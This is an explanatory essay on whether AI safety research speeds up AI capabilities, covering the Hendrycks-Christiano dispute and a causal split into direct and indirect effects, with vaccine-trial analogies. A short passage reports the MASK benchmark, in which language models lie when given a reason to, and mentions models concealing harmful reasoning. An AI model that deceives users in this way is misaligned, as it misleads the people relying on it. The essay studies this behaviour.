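# Direct and Indirect Capability Externalities of AI Safety Research

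## Safety research, general capabilities and externalities

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems do now or might do later. It includes training methods that stop chatbots from helping with cyberattacks, tests for dishonest answers, and tools for examining how models work internally. Some of this work also makes AI more capable or speeds up AI progress, even when the people doing it only wanted to improve safety. Researchers call this side effect a *capabilities externality*. They disagree about how large it is, which kinds of research produce it, and whether safety researchers should worry about it.

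Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it depends on details of how developers make them.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are the model's *weights*. The network predicts what comes next in a text, and training adjusts the weights to improve its predictions.

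Training starts with *pretraining*. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the internet, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues text.

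*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the second stage of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models gave the correct name, but only the second produced an answer a customer would want. People in this debate dispute whether that kind of improvement is a gain in capability.

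The second stage is *post-training*, and this report refers often to two of its methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects examples of good answers and trains the model further on them, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, starts with a model that can already respond to questions. People compare its answers and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer uses their choices to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate any given answer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

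According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match a particular text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, whereas RLHF works on the whole response and also supplies examples of what to avoid. He reports that RLHF generalises far better to subjects outside the training examples. However, it needs more computing power, data and time. Its typical failure arises because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. If the developer optimises too hard against it, the scores keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

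RLHF is the central case in this subject because it can improve both safety and capabilities. An early and popular use of it was for safety, to make models both helpful and harmless. But Lambert also credits this kind of preference training with "a smaller bump in capabilities at the same time", and he thinks developers who want the strongest model cannot easily skip it.

Developers now also use post-training to apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which need no human rater. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. The stage of development in which many safety techniques operate has therefore also become a main source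 of new capability. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a given piece of research is meant to improve safety or capability.

### Interpretability and ablation

*Interpretability* research studies what happens inside a neural network. A developer can read all of a model's weights and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer, because the weights are just an enormous list of numbers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic spent years trying to break a network down into components that a person could understand, and then to describe how those components interact to produce behaviour. The team has since moved towards work that could help with safety within about six to eighteen months, such as detecting when a model is reasoning towards something harmful but shows no sign of it in the text it writes.

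Unlike RLHF, interpretability research doesn't have to change a model's weights. If a researcher only studies a model and publishes her findings, any effect her work has on the speed of AI progress must come from something other than improving that model.

Researchers often measure how much a technique contributes to a model with an *ablation study*. The word comes from surgery, where it means removal. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits its use for technical systems to Newell, who proposed removing components of a complex program and watching how performance changed. Researchers still use the same basic design: they remove one part of the system, run it again, and treat the difference in results as that part's contribution. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, lists a variant in which the researcher replaces the component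 with a simpler one to see how much its particular design matters.

In an ablation of RLHF, a developer might train one model with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, train a second with supervised fine-tuning alone, and give both the same reasoning problems. If the first model hypothetically solved 62 per cent of them and the second 60, RLHF would have added two percentage points on that test. It might have added more or less on another test, as the guide also notes.

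### The 2022 definition

The usual meaning of "capabilities externality" here comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to thinking about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential). The paper informally defines *general capabilities* as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its ability to make sequences of decisions in typical environments, its reasoning on typical problems, "and so on". The word "typical" matters because, by a well-known theorem, no learning method outperforms the others when performance is averaged over every mathematically definable task, so no model can be better at all of them. General capabilities are abilities that help with most of the tasks people actually have.

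Hendrycks and Mazeika compare three models on a graph, with general capabilities on one axis and a score on some safety metric on the other. Model A is the starting point. A researcher trying to raise its safety score could succeed by producing either model B, which is safer by that metric but no more capable than A, or model C, which is both safer and more capable. They call the increase in general capabilities from A to C a capabilities externality.

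C beats A on both counts, but Hendrycks and Mazeika think its effect on safety is less clear than B's, because more capability can help or harm safety. An agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause damage by accident, but it is also better equipped to cause damage on purpose or to serve someone who wants to. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from an AI safety textbook, notes that a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers and may also be better at deceiving people. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow an old distinction from moral philosophy to explain that someone can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

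C may also be no safer than the next model would have been anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. They plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and by how well they detected anomalies. The more accurate classifiers were generally better at detecting anomalies. A researcher who improves anomaly detection merely by making the classifier more accurate is therefore following a trend that the field was already following. Other methods in the same plot improved detection without much change in accuracy, so B is possible in practice.

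*Safetywashing* (2024) uses the phrase "differential safety progress" for the improvement of safety properties relative to overall capabilities. It warns that when people ignore this distinction, a company can train a larger model whose safety scores rise along with all its other scores, and advertise the result as progress on safety.

Some goals that sound purely about safety also involve general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika, for example, split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being confident to the right degree) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true). Accuracy is a general capability, so a project to make models "more truthful" could consist almost entirely of making them more knowledgeable. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty.

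Hendrycks and Mazeika raise the same objection to learning from human preferences, referring to the research behind RLHF. When people rate summaries, code or answers to questions, they prefer the output of smarter models, so training on their ratings can amount to training for intelligence. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure such side effects and try to avoid them, but add that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves and that humanity will eventually need them.

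This definition is sensible for comparing models but narrow as an account of where capability comes from. Each point on the graph is a single model, so the graph leaves out the companies, customers and engineers around that model.

### Why the pace of progress matters

Capability externalities usually cause concern because they could bring forward the arrival of very capable AI systems, leaving researchers less time to solve *alignment*, the problem of making such systems reliably do what their developers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and finding out may take years.

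Suppose that alignment needs ten more years of work and that dangerously capable AI will arrive in eight, so the work will finish two years late. A new safety technique saves one year of work, but it also speeds up AI progress, so dangerous AI arrives three months sooner. The shortfall drops from two years to fifteen months, which makes the technique well worth having. If it had brought dangerous AI forward by eighteen months instead, the shortfall would have grown to two and a half years. The technique saves a year of alignment work in both cases. The cases differ only in the *acceleration*, meaning how much sooner a given level of AI capability arrives.

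People who run AI companies now also argue that safety work needs more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He estimated that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, said he agreed.

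How developers use the time before AI becomes more capable matters a great deal. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses an economic model to compare two ways for a company to find computing power for safety research, either from customers or from capabilities research. Both directly produce the same amount of safety knowledge, but taking computing power from capabilities research also delays each new level of capability. The delay gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate before the next level arrives, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to the dangers of the current level. In the model's main comparison the first effect is larger, and computing power taken from capabilities research removes 25 per cent more risk than the same amount taken from customers. This advantage depends on safety research being productive enough. If it produces no knowledge, slower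 progress only means more exposure. The 25 per cent figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not a measurement, but the same reasoning applies in reverse to acceleration, which harms safety to the extent that people would have learned something useful in the lost months.

Delay also does other kinds of harm, which some people consider decisive. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Anyone who gives enough weight to deaths like that, and less to the chance of catastrophe, will regard faster progress as good. Others see a race between countries. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, if an American safety technique also sped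 up American AI, the speedup would be a further benefit to the country.

People who take the risks seriously can also think that speed is only one factor in them. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger is not a fixed probability and depends heavily on how people build and govern the technology, including what safeguards they install, how carefully they train a model, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A safety technique that improves those choices might be worth developing even if it considerably sped up AI development.

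Economists use the word "externality" for any effect of an activity on people who had no part in the decision, whether harmful, like smoke from a factory, or beneficial, like the protection that one person's vaccination gives the neighbours. A capabilities externality is likewise a side effect, and whether it does harm depends on the arguments above about time, exposure and benefit.

The size of the side effect and where to look for it are separate questions, and the graph of three models can mislead on both. Model B is no more capable than model A, so the researcher who made it caused no externality under the 2022 definition. Yet B might be the first version that a company is willing to sell, and the company might spend the revenue on training a much larger model. An ablation study of B would miss this effect because the larger model does not exist when the researcher runs the tests. This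 leaves open whether a technique that doesn't change a model's test scores can still speed up AI, and if so, by how much.

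## Direct effects and indirect channels

A safety technique can speed up AI progress without changing a model's test scores, because it can change what customers, investors and engineers do. The *direct effect* of a technique is the change in a model's general capabilities when a developer applies the technique to that model and everything outside the model stays the same, including the budget, the staff and the demand for the product. An *indirect channel* is a route by which safety research changes the pace of AI progress through markets, money, tools, ideas or people. The *total effect* is the direct effect and the effects of all the indirect channels together, compared with a world in which nobody did the research.

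Adding the effects together doesn't give the total, because they come in different units. Researchers measure a direct effect in points on a test, but they would state the total effect, an acceleration, in weeks or months. A technique that adds two points on a reasoning test speeds up progress only if a leading developer uses it and would not soon have gained those points another way. *Replaceability*, the extent to which someone else would soon have done the same work, reduces the indirect effects too.

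### How a safety paper could speed up AI

The most obvious channel is *commercial viability*. As in the earlier example of model B, a safety technique makes a product fit to sell, and the company spends the revenue on its next model, which arrives sooner as a result. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a cleaning robot that nobody could sell at a profit because it occasionally kills babies. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* treats the same mechanism as good news. It argues that safety techniques can give a company an edge over its competitors, and that research will make the expensive ones cheaper, as it did with solar panels.

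*Investment* depends on what people expect AI to earn, so it can change before any revenue arrives. If a safety technique makes a company's product impressive or dependable enough, investors may expect more from the whole industry. They then fund the company's rivals too, and firms that had been holding back decide to compete. The technique can therefore speed up companies that never use it. Revenue also attracts investors, so adding separate estimates of the revenue and investment channels risks counting some of the money twice.

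*Reusable tools and ideas* can advance capabilities without customers. A safety researcher might write software for her experiments, publish a dataset or explain how part of a network works. Her work might then save a capabilities researcher a month or give him an idea he would not have had, even if her safety technique failed. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge this effect in one of their own projects, where the team modified a popular software library to generate text faster. They judged the effect small because similar tools already existed.

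The last channel is *trained researchers*. A student joins a safety programme, learns to train and examine large models, and later takes a job improving them. Progress speeds up to the extent that she does the job better than whoever would otherwise have had it, or that she would never have entered the field without the programme.

All of these channels can also slow capabilities progress. A bank might cancel its chatbot order after a paper shows that chatbots lie under pressure, and a safety programme might draw talented engineers away from capabilities work.

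### The dispute between Hendrycks and Christiano

In January 2023 Dan Hendrycks, co-author of the 2022 definition, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on RLHF, disagreed about whether effects like these should count as capabilities externalities, in comments on the LessWrong post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Altman had said that people talk about capabilities and alignment as if they were separate directions, when "they're almost the same thing". Christiano rejected part of this, but thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, such as RLHF and robustness (making models behave properly on unusual or hostile inputs). Hendrycks replied that safety researchers have plenty to do that does not improve capabilities, including work on transparency, anomaly detection, honesty and most research on adversarial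 robustness (protecting models against inputs designed to fool them).

Christiano thought this list was too generous. He wrote that unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications, so any work that makes practical systems more robust also makes the products more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, because confident false statements were a major obstacle to many uses, including anything Google might deploy. He thought the externalities of interpretability work, though not always big, were often far from zero, especially when the work reveals what a model is doing. He expected the field to make much of its progress by solving problems people actually have, and a lot of useful safety research solves those same problems.

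Christiano's argument is better read as a conditional than as a proposal to define capability as commercial value. If commercial value counts, then most practical safety work has externalities, and a rule against externalities would forbid most of it. Christiano put "capabilities externalities" in quotation marks when he used the phrase in this sense, and he complained that people were using "capabilities" for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, which he found much too fuzzy. He preferred to score a project by its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, where X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. A project that yields ten units of safety and one of acceleration then beats a project that yields one unit of safety and no acceleration, as long as X is below nine. He also believed, based on a rough estimate, that the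 acceleration was small.

Hendrycks answered that by general capabilities he meant abilities such as prediction, classification, reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, rather than anything that makes something more valuable. In computer vision, the main measure is accuracy on ImageNet, because it predicts performance on many other tasks, and work on adversarial robustness tends to lower it. Hendrycks accepted that safety has commercial value and could bring dangerous AI closer, but he considered this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and preferred to concentrate on what researchers can measure. He also thought the same worry would apply to any discussion of existential risk, since it draws attention and perhaps investment to AI, and he considered that a poor reason to keep the subject secret.

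The two definitions classify the same work quite differently. If anything that raises a product's value is a capability, a well-designed chat window is one. Altman said in the interview that OpenAI had offered the model behind ChatGPT to programmers for about ten months before making ChatGPT, so by his account much of what was new at the launch was the product around the model. Hendrycks's definition sensibly excludes the chat window, and it also excludes everything that investors and competitors did after seeing it.

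Hendrycks's definition, though, mixes two senses of capability that *When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes: what a system is able to do, and how well people can get what they want by using it. Alignment research improves the second almost by definition. Hendrycks's list consists mostly of the first, but helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions belong at least partly to the second. A technique that only makes a model follow instructions better therefore counts as a gain in general capabilities on his list, even if it doesn't improve the model's knowledge or reasoning. His main example of harm is also awkward for him because it involves an indirect channel. He blamed InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that used RLHF, for making ChatGPT arrive sooner and so drawing billions of dollars into AI.

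Hendrycks allowed that the boundary could shift. He wrote that if adversarial robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would flood into it, and safety researchers should then work on something else. On this view, research that has no capability externalities now could have many in a few years.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Some of the disagreement over honesty comes from different uses of the word. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids asserting falsehoods, which requires it to know things. Hendrycks thought that a model trained to seek the truth as hard as possible would become a general research assistant, which people would probably use for capabilities research. This is why he counts only calibration and honesty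 as safety goals, and accuracy as a capability.

The American poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. If a model believes it was 15 per cent and gives that figure when asked, the model is honest but inaccurate. If it believes the correct figure but writes 4 per cent in a press release because the user wants good news, its belief is accurate but it is dishonest. If it states 99 per cent confidence in answers like these and half of them are wrong, it is badly calibrated.

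Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this split in *The MASK Benchmark*, which Hendrycks co-authored. They put each model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as its belief, and recorded a lie whenever its earlier statement contradicted that belief. The test has 1,500 examples. Among the models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from about 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match), but honesty fell (−0.60).

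These results support Hendrycks's view that honesty is distinct from capability, since the more capable models tended to be less honest. They are weaker evidence about externalities, because a comparison of existing models can't show how making a model more honest would affect its reasoning.

They also suggest that Hendrycks and Christiano were partly talking about different things. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying excludes hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model produces without believing otherwise. Hallucinations are a large part of the confident false statements that worried Christiano. The remedy for them is more accuracy or better calibration, so the two men really conflict over calibration, which Hendrycks classifies as safety and which is worth a lot of money. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that being calibrated takes much less computation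 than being accurate. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so.

### Critch's argument

Both men assumed that one could label work as safety research and then ask about its side effects. Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Someone can ask an obedient AI to help build an unsafe one, for instance by writing code. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. A truthful AI will give true answers to someone building something dangerous.

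Critch also claims that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines". Companies quickly use better ways of making AI do what they want to ship products and to build tools for their own engineers. These tools can speed up AI development without attracting customers or investors. For example, a coding assistant that follows instructions better can help engineers build its successor faster, even if its own test scores stay the same.

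Critch bases these claims on about fifteen years of watching and taking part in discussions of existential risk. The claims concern the direction of the effect, not its size, so "almost always" is compatible with a speedup of only a few days. He also does not conclude that faster progress is always bad. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public begin to deal with AI, and he thinks an earlier arrival could be safer than dangerous AI appearing abruptly later, in a world with far more computing power for it to use.

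*When is AI safety research harmful* describes one way a developer's response can reverse the benefit of safety research. Suppose a company will release a model if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent. That threshold is far too high for everyone else, but the company would bear only a small part of the loss. It estimates the risk of its new model at 8 per cent and doesn't release it. Safety researchers then reduce the risk to 4 per cent, and the company releases the model. The public now faces a 4 per cent risk that it didn't face before the release. If the company would have released the model anyway, the same research halves the public's risk. In a talk on *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger uses the term "ditch of danger" for the range in which a system is aligned well enough that people have a huge incentive to deploy it, but not well enough to be trusted. A system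 with worse alignment would not be worth deploying.

The direct effect is still meaningful despite Critch's point, because researchers can compare a model with and without a technique. But finding no direct effect on capabilities doesn't show that the technique makes the world safer.

### Hard cases

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot but its lawyers fear that the model will reveal customers' account details. A safety team adds a filter that blocks suspicious answers. It also blocks some good ones, and the model's score on a general test drops from 80 to 77. The direct effect on capability is a loss of three points, or zero if the filter is counted as a separate program and the model's own score is still 80. The bank then signs a contract, and the developer spends the money on a larger model. The indirect effect is a gain in capability.

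Real safety research can fit this pattern. In a questionnaire, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers whether their work trades off against "raw intelligence, other general capabilities, or economic utility", so they too treat economic value as separate from capability. In one completed example, the researchers report that their method for resisting hostile inputs lowers accuracy and makes training considerably more expensive, but they hope companies will decide it is worth these drawbacks. A company might well decide so because customers will pay for the added security, and the research could then advance capabilities through the commercial channel.

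A method that reduces confident falsehoods is harder to classify. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. The newer model is two percentage points worse on accuracy, but if a wrong answer loses a point and a refusal scores zero, it scores −4 and the older one −51. The size and sign of the direct effect therefore depend on the scoring rule. OpenAI argues against the usual rule, accuracy, because it rewards guessing.

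The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate one technique. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It reports that moderately rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning cut wrong answers significantly without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. The direct effect on an accuracy-only test is therefore roughly zero or slightly negative. The indirect effect could be large, since a customer who has to check every answer will pay a good deal for a model that flags its uncertain answers.

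Suppose an interpretability researcher discovers how a model copies information from earlier in a text, and an engineer uses her finding to design a more efficient network. Her work has no direct effect, because she didn't change the model she studied. The new design may have a large direct effect on the engineer's models, and her paper contributed indirectly by supplying an idea. In the 2023 exchange, Hendrycks said he could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability, while another commenter expected such research to inspire better architectures. *A rocket interpretability analogy* cites the Hyena architecture as an example. The distinction is less clear if the researcher builds the new network herself and publishes it in the same paper. A reader could then consider the architecture part of her safety technique and classify the same effect as direct.

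Publishing a safety benchmark changes no model's weights, so it has no direct effect on capabilities. If developers then train their models to score well on it, that training has a direct effect, and the benchmark is an indirect cause. What the models gain depends on which abilities raise the score. *Safetywashing* reports that it is difficult to predict which benchmarks will be independent of general capabilities, and a benchmark's relationship to those capabilities can change. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they had picked up more of the misconceptions, but still larger models later did better.

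## What an ablation study measures and what it leaves out

In an ablation study, a developer trains two models, one with the technique and one without it, while her budget, staff and rivals stay the same. The difference between the models therefore can't include the technique's effects on budgets, staff or rivals, however carefully she runs the experiment.

### Splitting the total effect in two

Let F be the capability of the world's best AI system at some later date, say in five years. F depends on t, which is 1 if developers use a certain safety technique and 0 if they don't. F also depends on W, the state of the world they work in: how much money AI companies have, who works for them, which tools they can use and how many firms compete. W itself depends on t. W(1) is the world that develops once the technique exists and investors, customers and rivals have reacted to it, and W(0) is the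 world that would have developed without it.

The total effect of the technique is

F(1, W(1)) − F(0, W(0)).

It splits into a direct part,

F(1, W(0)) − F(0, W(0)),

and an indirect part,

F(1, W(1)) − F(1, W(0)).

The term F(1, W(0)) has opposite signs in the two parts, so it cancels in their sum. Both parts are amounts of F, so they share a unit, unlike test points and months of acceleration.

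In an example with invented numbers, frontier capability is 100 without the technique, 100.3 if developers use it and nothing else changes, and 102 if they use it and the rest of the world reacts. The direct part is 0.3, the indirect part is 1.7 and the total is 2. A perfect ablation would find 0.3, or 15 per cent of the total. If the research instead draws attention to how badly chatbots behave and scares off investors, capability might end up at 99.5 rather than 102. The indirect part would then be −0.8 and the technique would have slowed AI down overall, but the ablation would still find 0.3, as it would whatever the indirect effect was.

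An ablation estimates the direct part for only one model, at the time of the experiment. How that estimate relates to F depends on adoption, replaceability, and whether the gain carries over to developers' later models.

The middle term, F(1, W(0)), describes developers who use the technique in a world that has not reacted to it. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) calls such quantities "cross-world counterfactuals" because they combine one treatment with the consequences of the other. Nobody can observe this situation over five years, but an ablation comes close to it on a small scale, because one extra training run is too minor to move a market.

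If the technique is already in wide use, both models in the experiment belong to the world W(1), and the ablation estimates F(1, W(1)) − F(0, W(1)). Suppose F(0, W(1)) is 101.4, because a developer who dropped the technique today would still benefit from all the money it had brought in. The ablation now gives 0.6 instead of 0.3, perhaps because the technique works better on the larger models that the money paid for. The indirect part shrinks to 1.4, and the total is still 2. Either split is legitimate, but adding the direct part of the first to the indirect part of the second gives the wrong total (0.3 + 1.4 = 1.7).

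### Pearl's definitions

This way of splitting an effect comes from causal inference. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl explains why the indirect part is harder to measure. A researcher can measure a direct effect by holding everything between cause and outcome constant. This method doesn't work for the indirect effect, because there is nothing she could hold constant that would block only the direct effect. For example, she can keep a company's budget fixed while changing its model, but keeping the model fixed would also prevent the market reaction that produces the indirect effect.

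Pearl isolates each effect by imagining that the other path is cut. In his example, if a firm conceals a decision from its competitor, the result shows the direct effect, without the competitor's response. If it bluffs the competitor into believing that it has taken the decision, the result shows the indirect effect. Similarly, an AI company that used a new safety technique in secret would produce something close to the direct effect alone, and an ablation resembles this case. A company that falsely announced a new technique would get the reactions of investors and rivals with no change in its models, at least until someone found out.

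Pearl also gives a good reason to care about direct effects. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which can cause them too. Its total effect therefore varies between populations, depending on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant. Its direct effect is biological and varies much less. Similarly, the effect of RLHF on a given model's reasoning should be much the same in a boom and in a slump, but its effect on investment would almost certainly differ. This supports Hendrycks's preference for what researchers can measure. But a woman deciding whether to take the pill wants to know her overall risk of a clot, and someone deciding whether to fund a piece of safety research likewise wants to know its total effect on capabilities.

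Hendrycks and Mazeika accept the general point when they discuss accidents. They warn against tracing each failure to a single root cause. They also warn against requiring researchers to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure, because that rules out indirect causes such as competitive pressure or a safety team's budget. If safety research deserves credit for its indirect benefits, its indirect effects on capabilities should probably count too.

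### Vaccines and interference

Statisticians say there is *interference* when treating one individual changes the outcome for another. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) point out in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* that causal inference usually assumes this doesn't happen, and that the assumption is obviously false for infectious diseases.

In the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, 8 people fell ill in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group, over almost the same total observation time. That gives an efficacy of 95 per cent. Both groups lived among the same neighbours and colleagues, so they had the same chance of meeting someone infectious. The 95 per cent therefore measures only the vaccine's direct effect and leaves out the protection that vaccinated people give others by not infecting them.

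This protection can be large. *Assessment of Vaccine Herd Protection* (Deen and Clemens, 2021) describes a cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, in which the vaccination rate happened to vary between neighbourhoods. Among placebo recipients, there were 7 cases of cholera per 1,000 people in the neighbourhoods with the lowest vaccination rates and 1.5 per 1,000 in those with the highest. Comparing each vaccinated person with a placebo recipient next door would have missed all of this benefit.

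It would also have made the vaccine look worse the better the vaccine worked. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) reports that in a later analysis of the Matlab data, the direct effect generally fell as coverage rose and no longer seemed significant at high coverage. When hardly anyone nearby has cholera, the vaccinated and the unvaccinated do about equally well.

The two models in an ablation are like the vaccinated person and her neighbour. Any effect the technique has on their surroundings reaches both, so comparing them doesn't measure it. The analogy is imperfect because herd protection usually reinforces a vaccine's direct benefit, while a safety technique's direct and indirect effects can oppose each other, as with the bank's filter.

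An economic example in Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, shows that the missing part can also have the opposite sign. A government wants to know how many more people would go to college if it paid every school leaver a subsidy p. It gives the subsidy to a few hundred of them and compares their enrolment with that of a control group. Let V(a, c) be the value of going to college when graduates earn a premium a and college costs c. The trial measures

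V(a(0), c − p) − V(a(0), c),

with the wage premium at its old level a(0), because a few hundred students can't change the labour market. If everyone gets the subsidy, more people graduate and the premium drops to a(p), so the true effect is

V(a(p), c − p) − V(a(0), c).

This has the same form as F(t, W(t)), with the wage premium in place of W. The trial overestimates the effect of the subsidy, and Wager and Xu cite a case in which ignoring the labour market would make the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

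### Why bigger experiments don't help

Larger models, more runs or a better set of benchmarks can improve only the estimate of the direct part. In the invented example, they would narrow that estimate from "somewhere between 0 and 1" to 0.3, but the study would still not measure the other 1.7.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) proves something similar for trials in markets. As the number of participants grows, the estimate from an ordinary randomised trial converges on the direct effect, which is the effect of treatment with market prices held fixed. The trial misses the indirect effect because treated and untreated participants face the same prices. To estimate the indirect effect, a researcher also needs to know how strongly the treatment shifts supply and demand, how supply and demand respond to prices, and how prices affect the outcome. The paper suggests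 adding small random price changes to the trial to estimate these quantities.

A rough equivalent for AI would be to multiply a technique's effect on AI spending by the effect of spending on progress. If a technique raised spending by 2 per cent, and each extra 1 per cent sped up progress by 0.3 per cent, the technique would speed up progress by 0.6 per cent through investment. These numbers are also invented, and an ablation could not measure either effect.

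The other remedy is to compare whole communities. In Kolkata, researchers divided a slum population into 80 clusters and offered a typhoid vaccine in half of them and a hepatitis vaccine in the others. According to Deen and Clemens, people who declined vaccination in the typhoid clusters had 44 per cent fewer cases of typhoid than people who declined it in the hepatitis clusters, though the confidence interval ran from 2 to 69 per cent. Among all residents, vaccinated or not, the reduction was 57 per cent. Only about 60 per cent of them had taken the vaccine, so without herd protection the vaccine would have had to be nearly perfect to produce that reduction.

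This works only if the clusters are numerous and separate. Wager and Xu note that a company with 200 million customers in 100 countries has a sample of at most 100 if it assigns treatments by country. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and they are hardly separate because they read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and raise money from the same investors. If one company invents a safety technique and its rivals also gain from it, comparing the company with its rivals will understate the effect.

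Vaccine researchers know this problem well. A typhoid trial in Karachi, designed similarly to the one in Kolkata, vaccinated only children and found no significant protection for the unvaccinated, probably because adults kept spreading the disease. In *Unmasking herd protection by an oral cholera vaccine in a cluster-randomized trial*, Ali, Qadri and colleagues (2019) reanalysed one of their own trials, which had not detected herd protection, to see whether the original analysis had hidden it. One remedy is the "fried-egg" design, in which researchers vaccinate a whole cluster but count cases only in its middle, far from the neighbouring clusters. In the innermost quarter of households in Kolkata, the reduction among all residents was 66 per cent instead of 57. This design would probably be hard to apply to AI research, because few if any laboratories are isolated from the others in this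 sense.

### How ablations can misjudge the direct effect

An ablation can also mismeasure the direct externality, and the most common reason is the choice of *baseline*, the model without the technique. In research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, several new methods had reportedly made training up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that adjusting a single setting of AdamW in a widely used recipe could make training of a small model twice as fast. None of the rival optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Similarly, if safety researchers carefully tune the model with their technique but not the baseline, they may hide a loss of capability or show a gain that isn't real.

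The baseline has also changed over time. Developers now often add a stage between pretraining and post-training that includes some instruction data, meaning examples of requests and good responses. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a small amount, such as 1 per cent of the training examples, significantly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. A model "without" supervised fine-tuning may therefore already have much of what supervised fine-tuning provides. As in the Matlab case, the untreated arm does well because the treatment has spread, so the measured difference shrinks even if the technique's total contribution does not.

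The test matters as much as the baseline. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measures of general capability such as scores on Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet. These would reveal many side effects, but a technique could leave both scores unchanged and still improve planning over long tasks, which neither measures.

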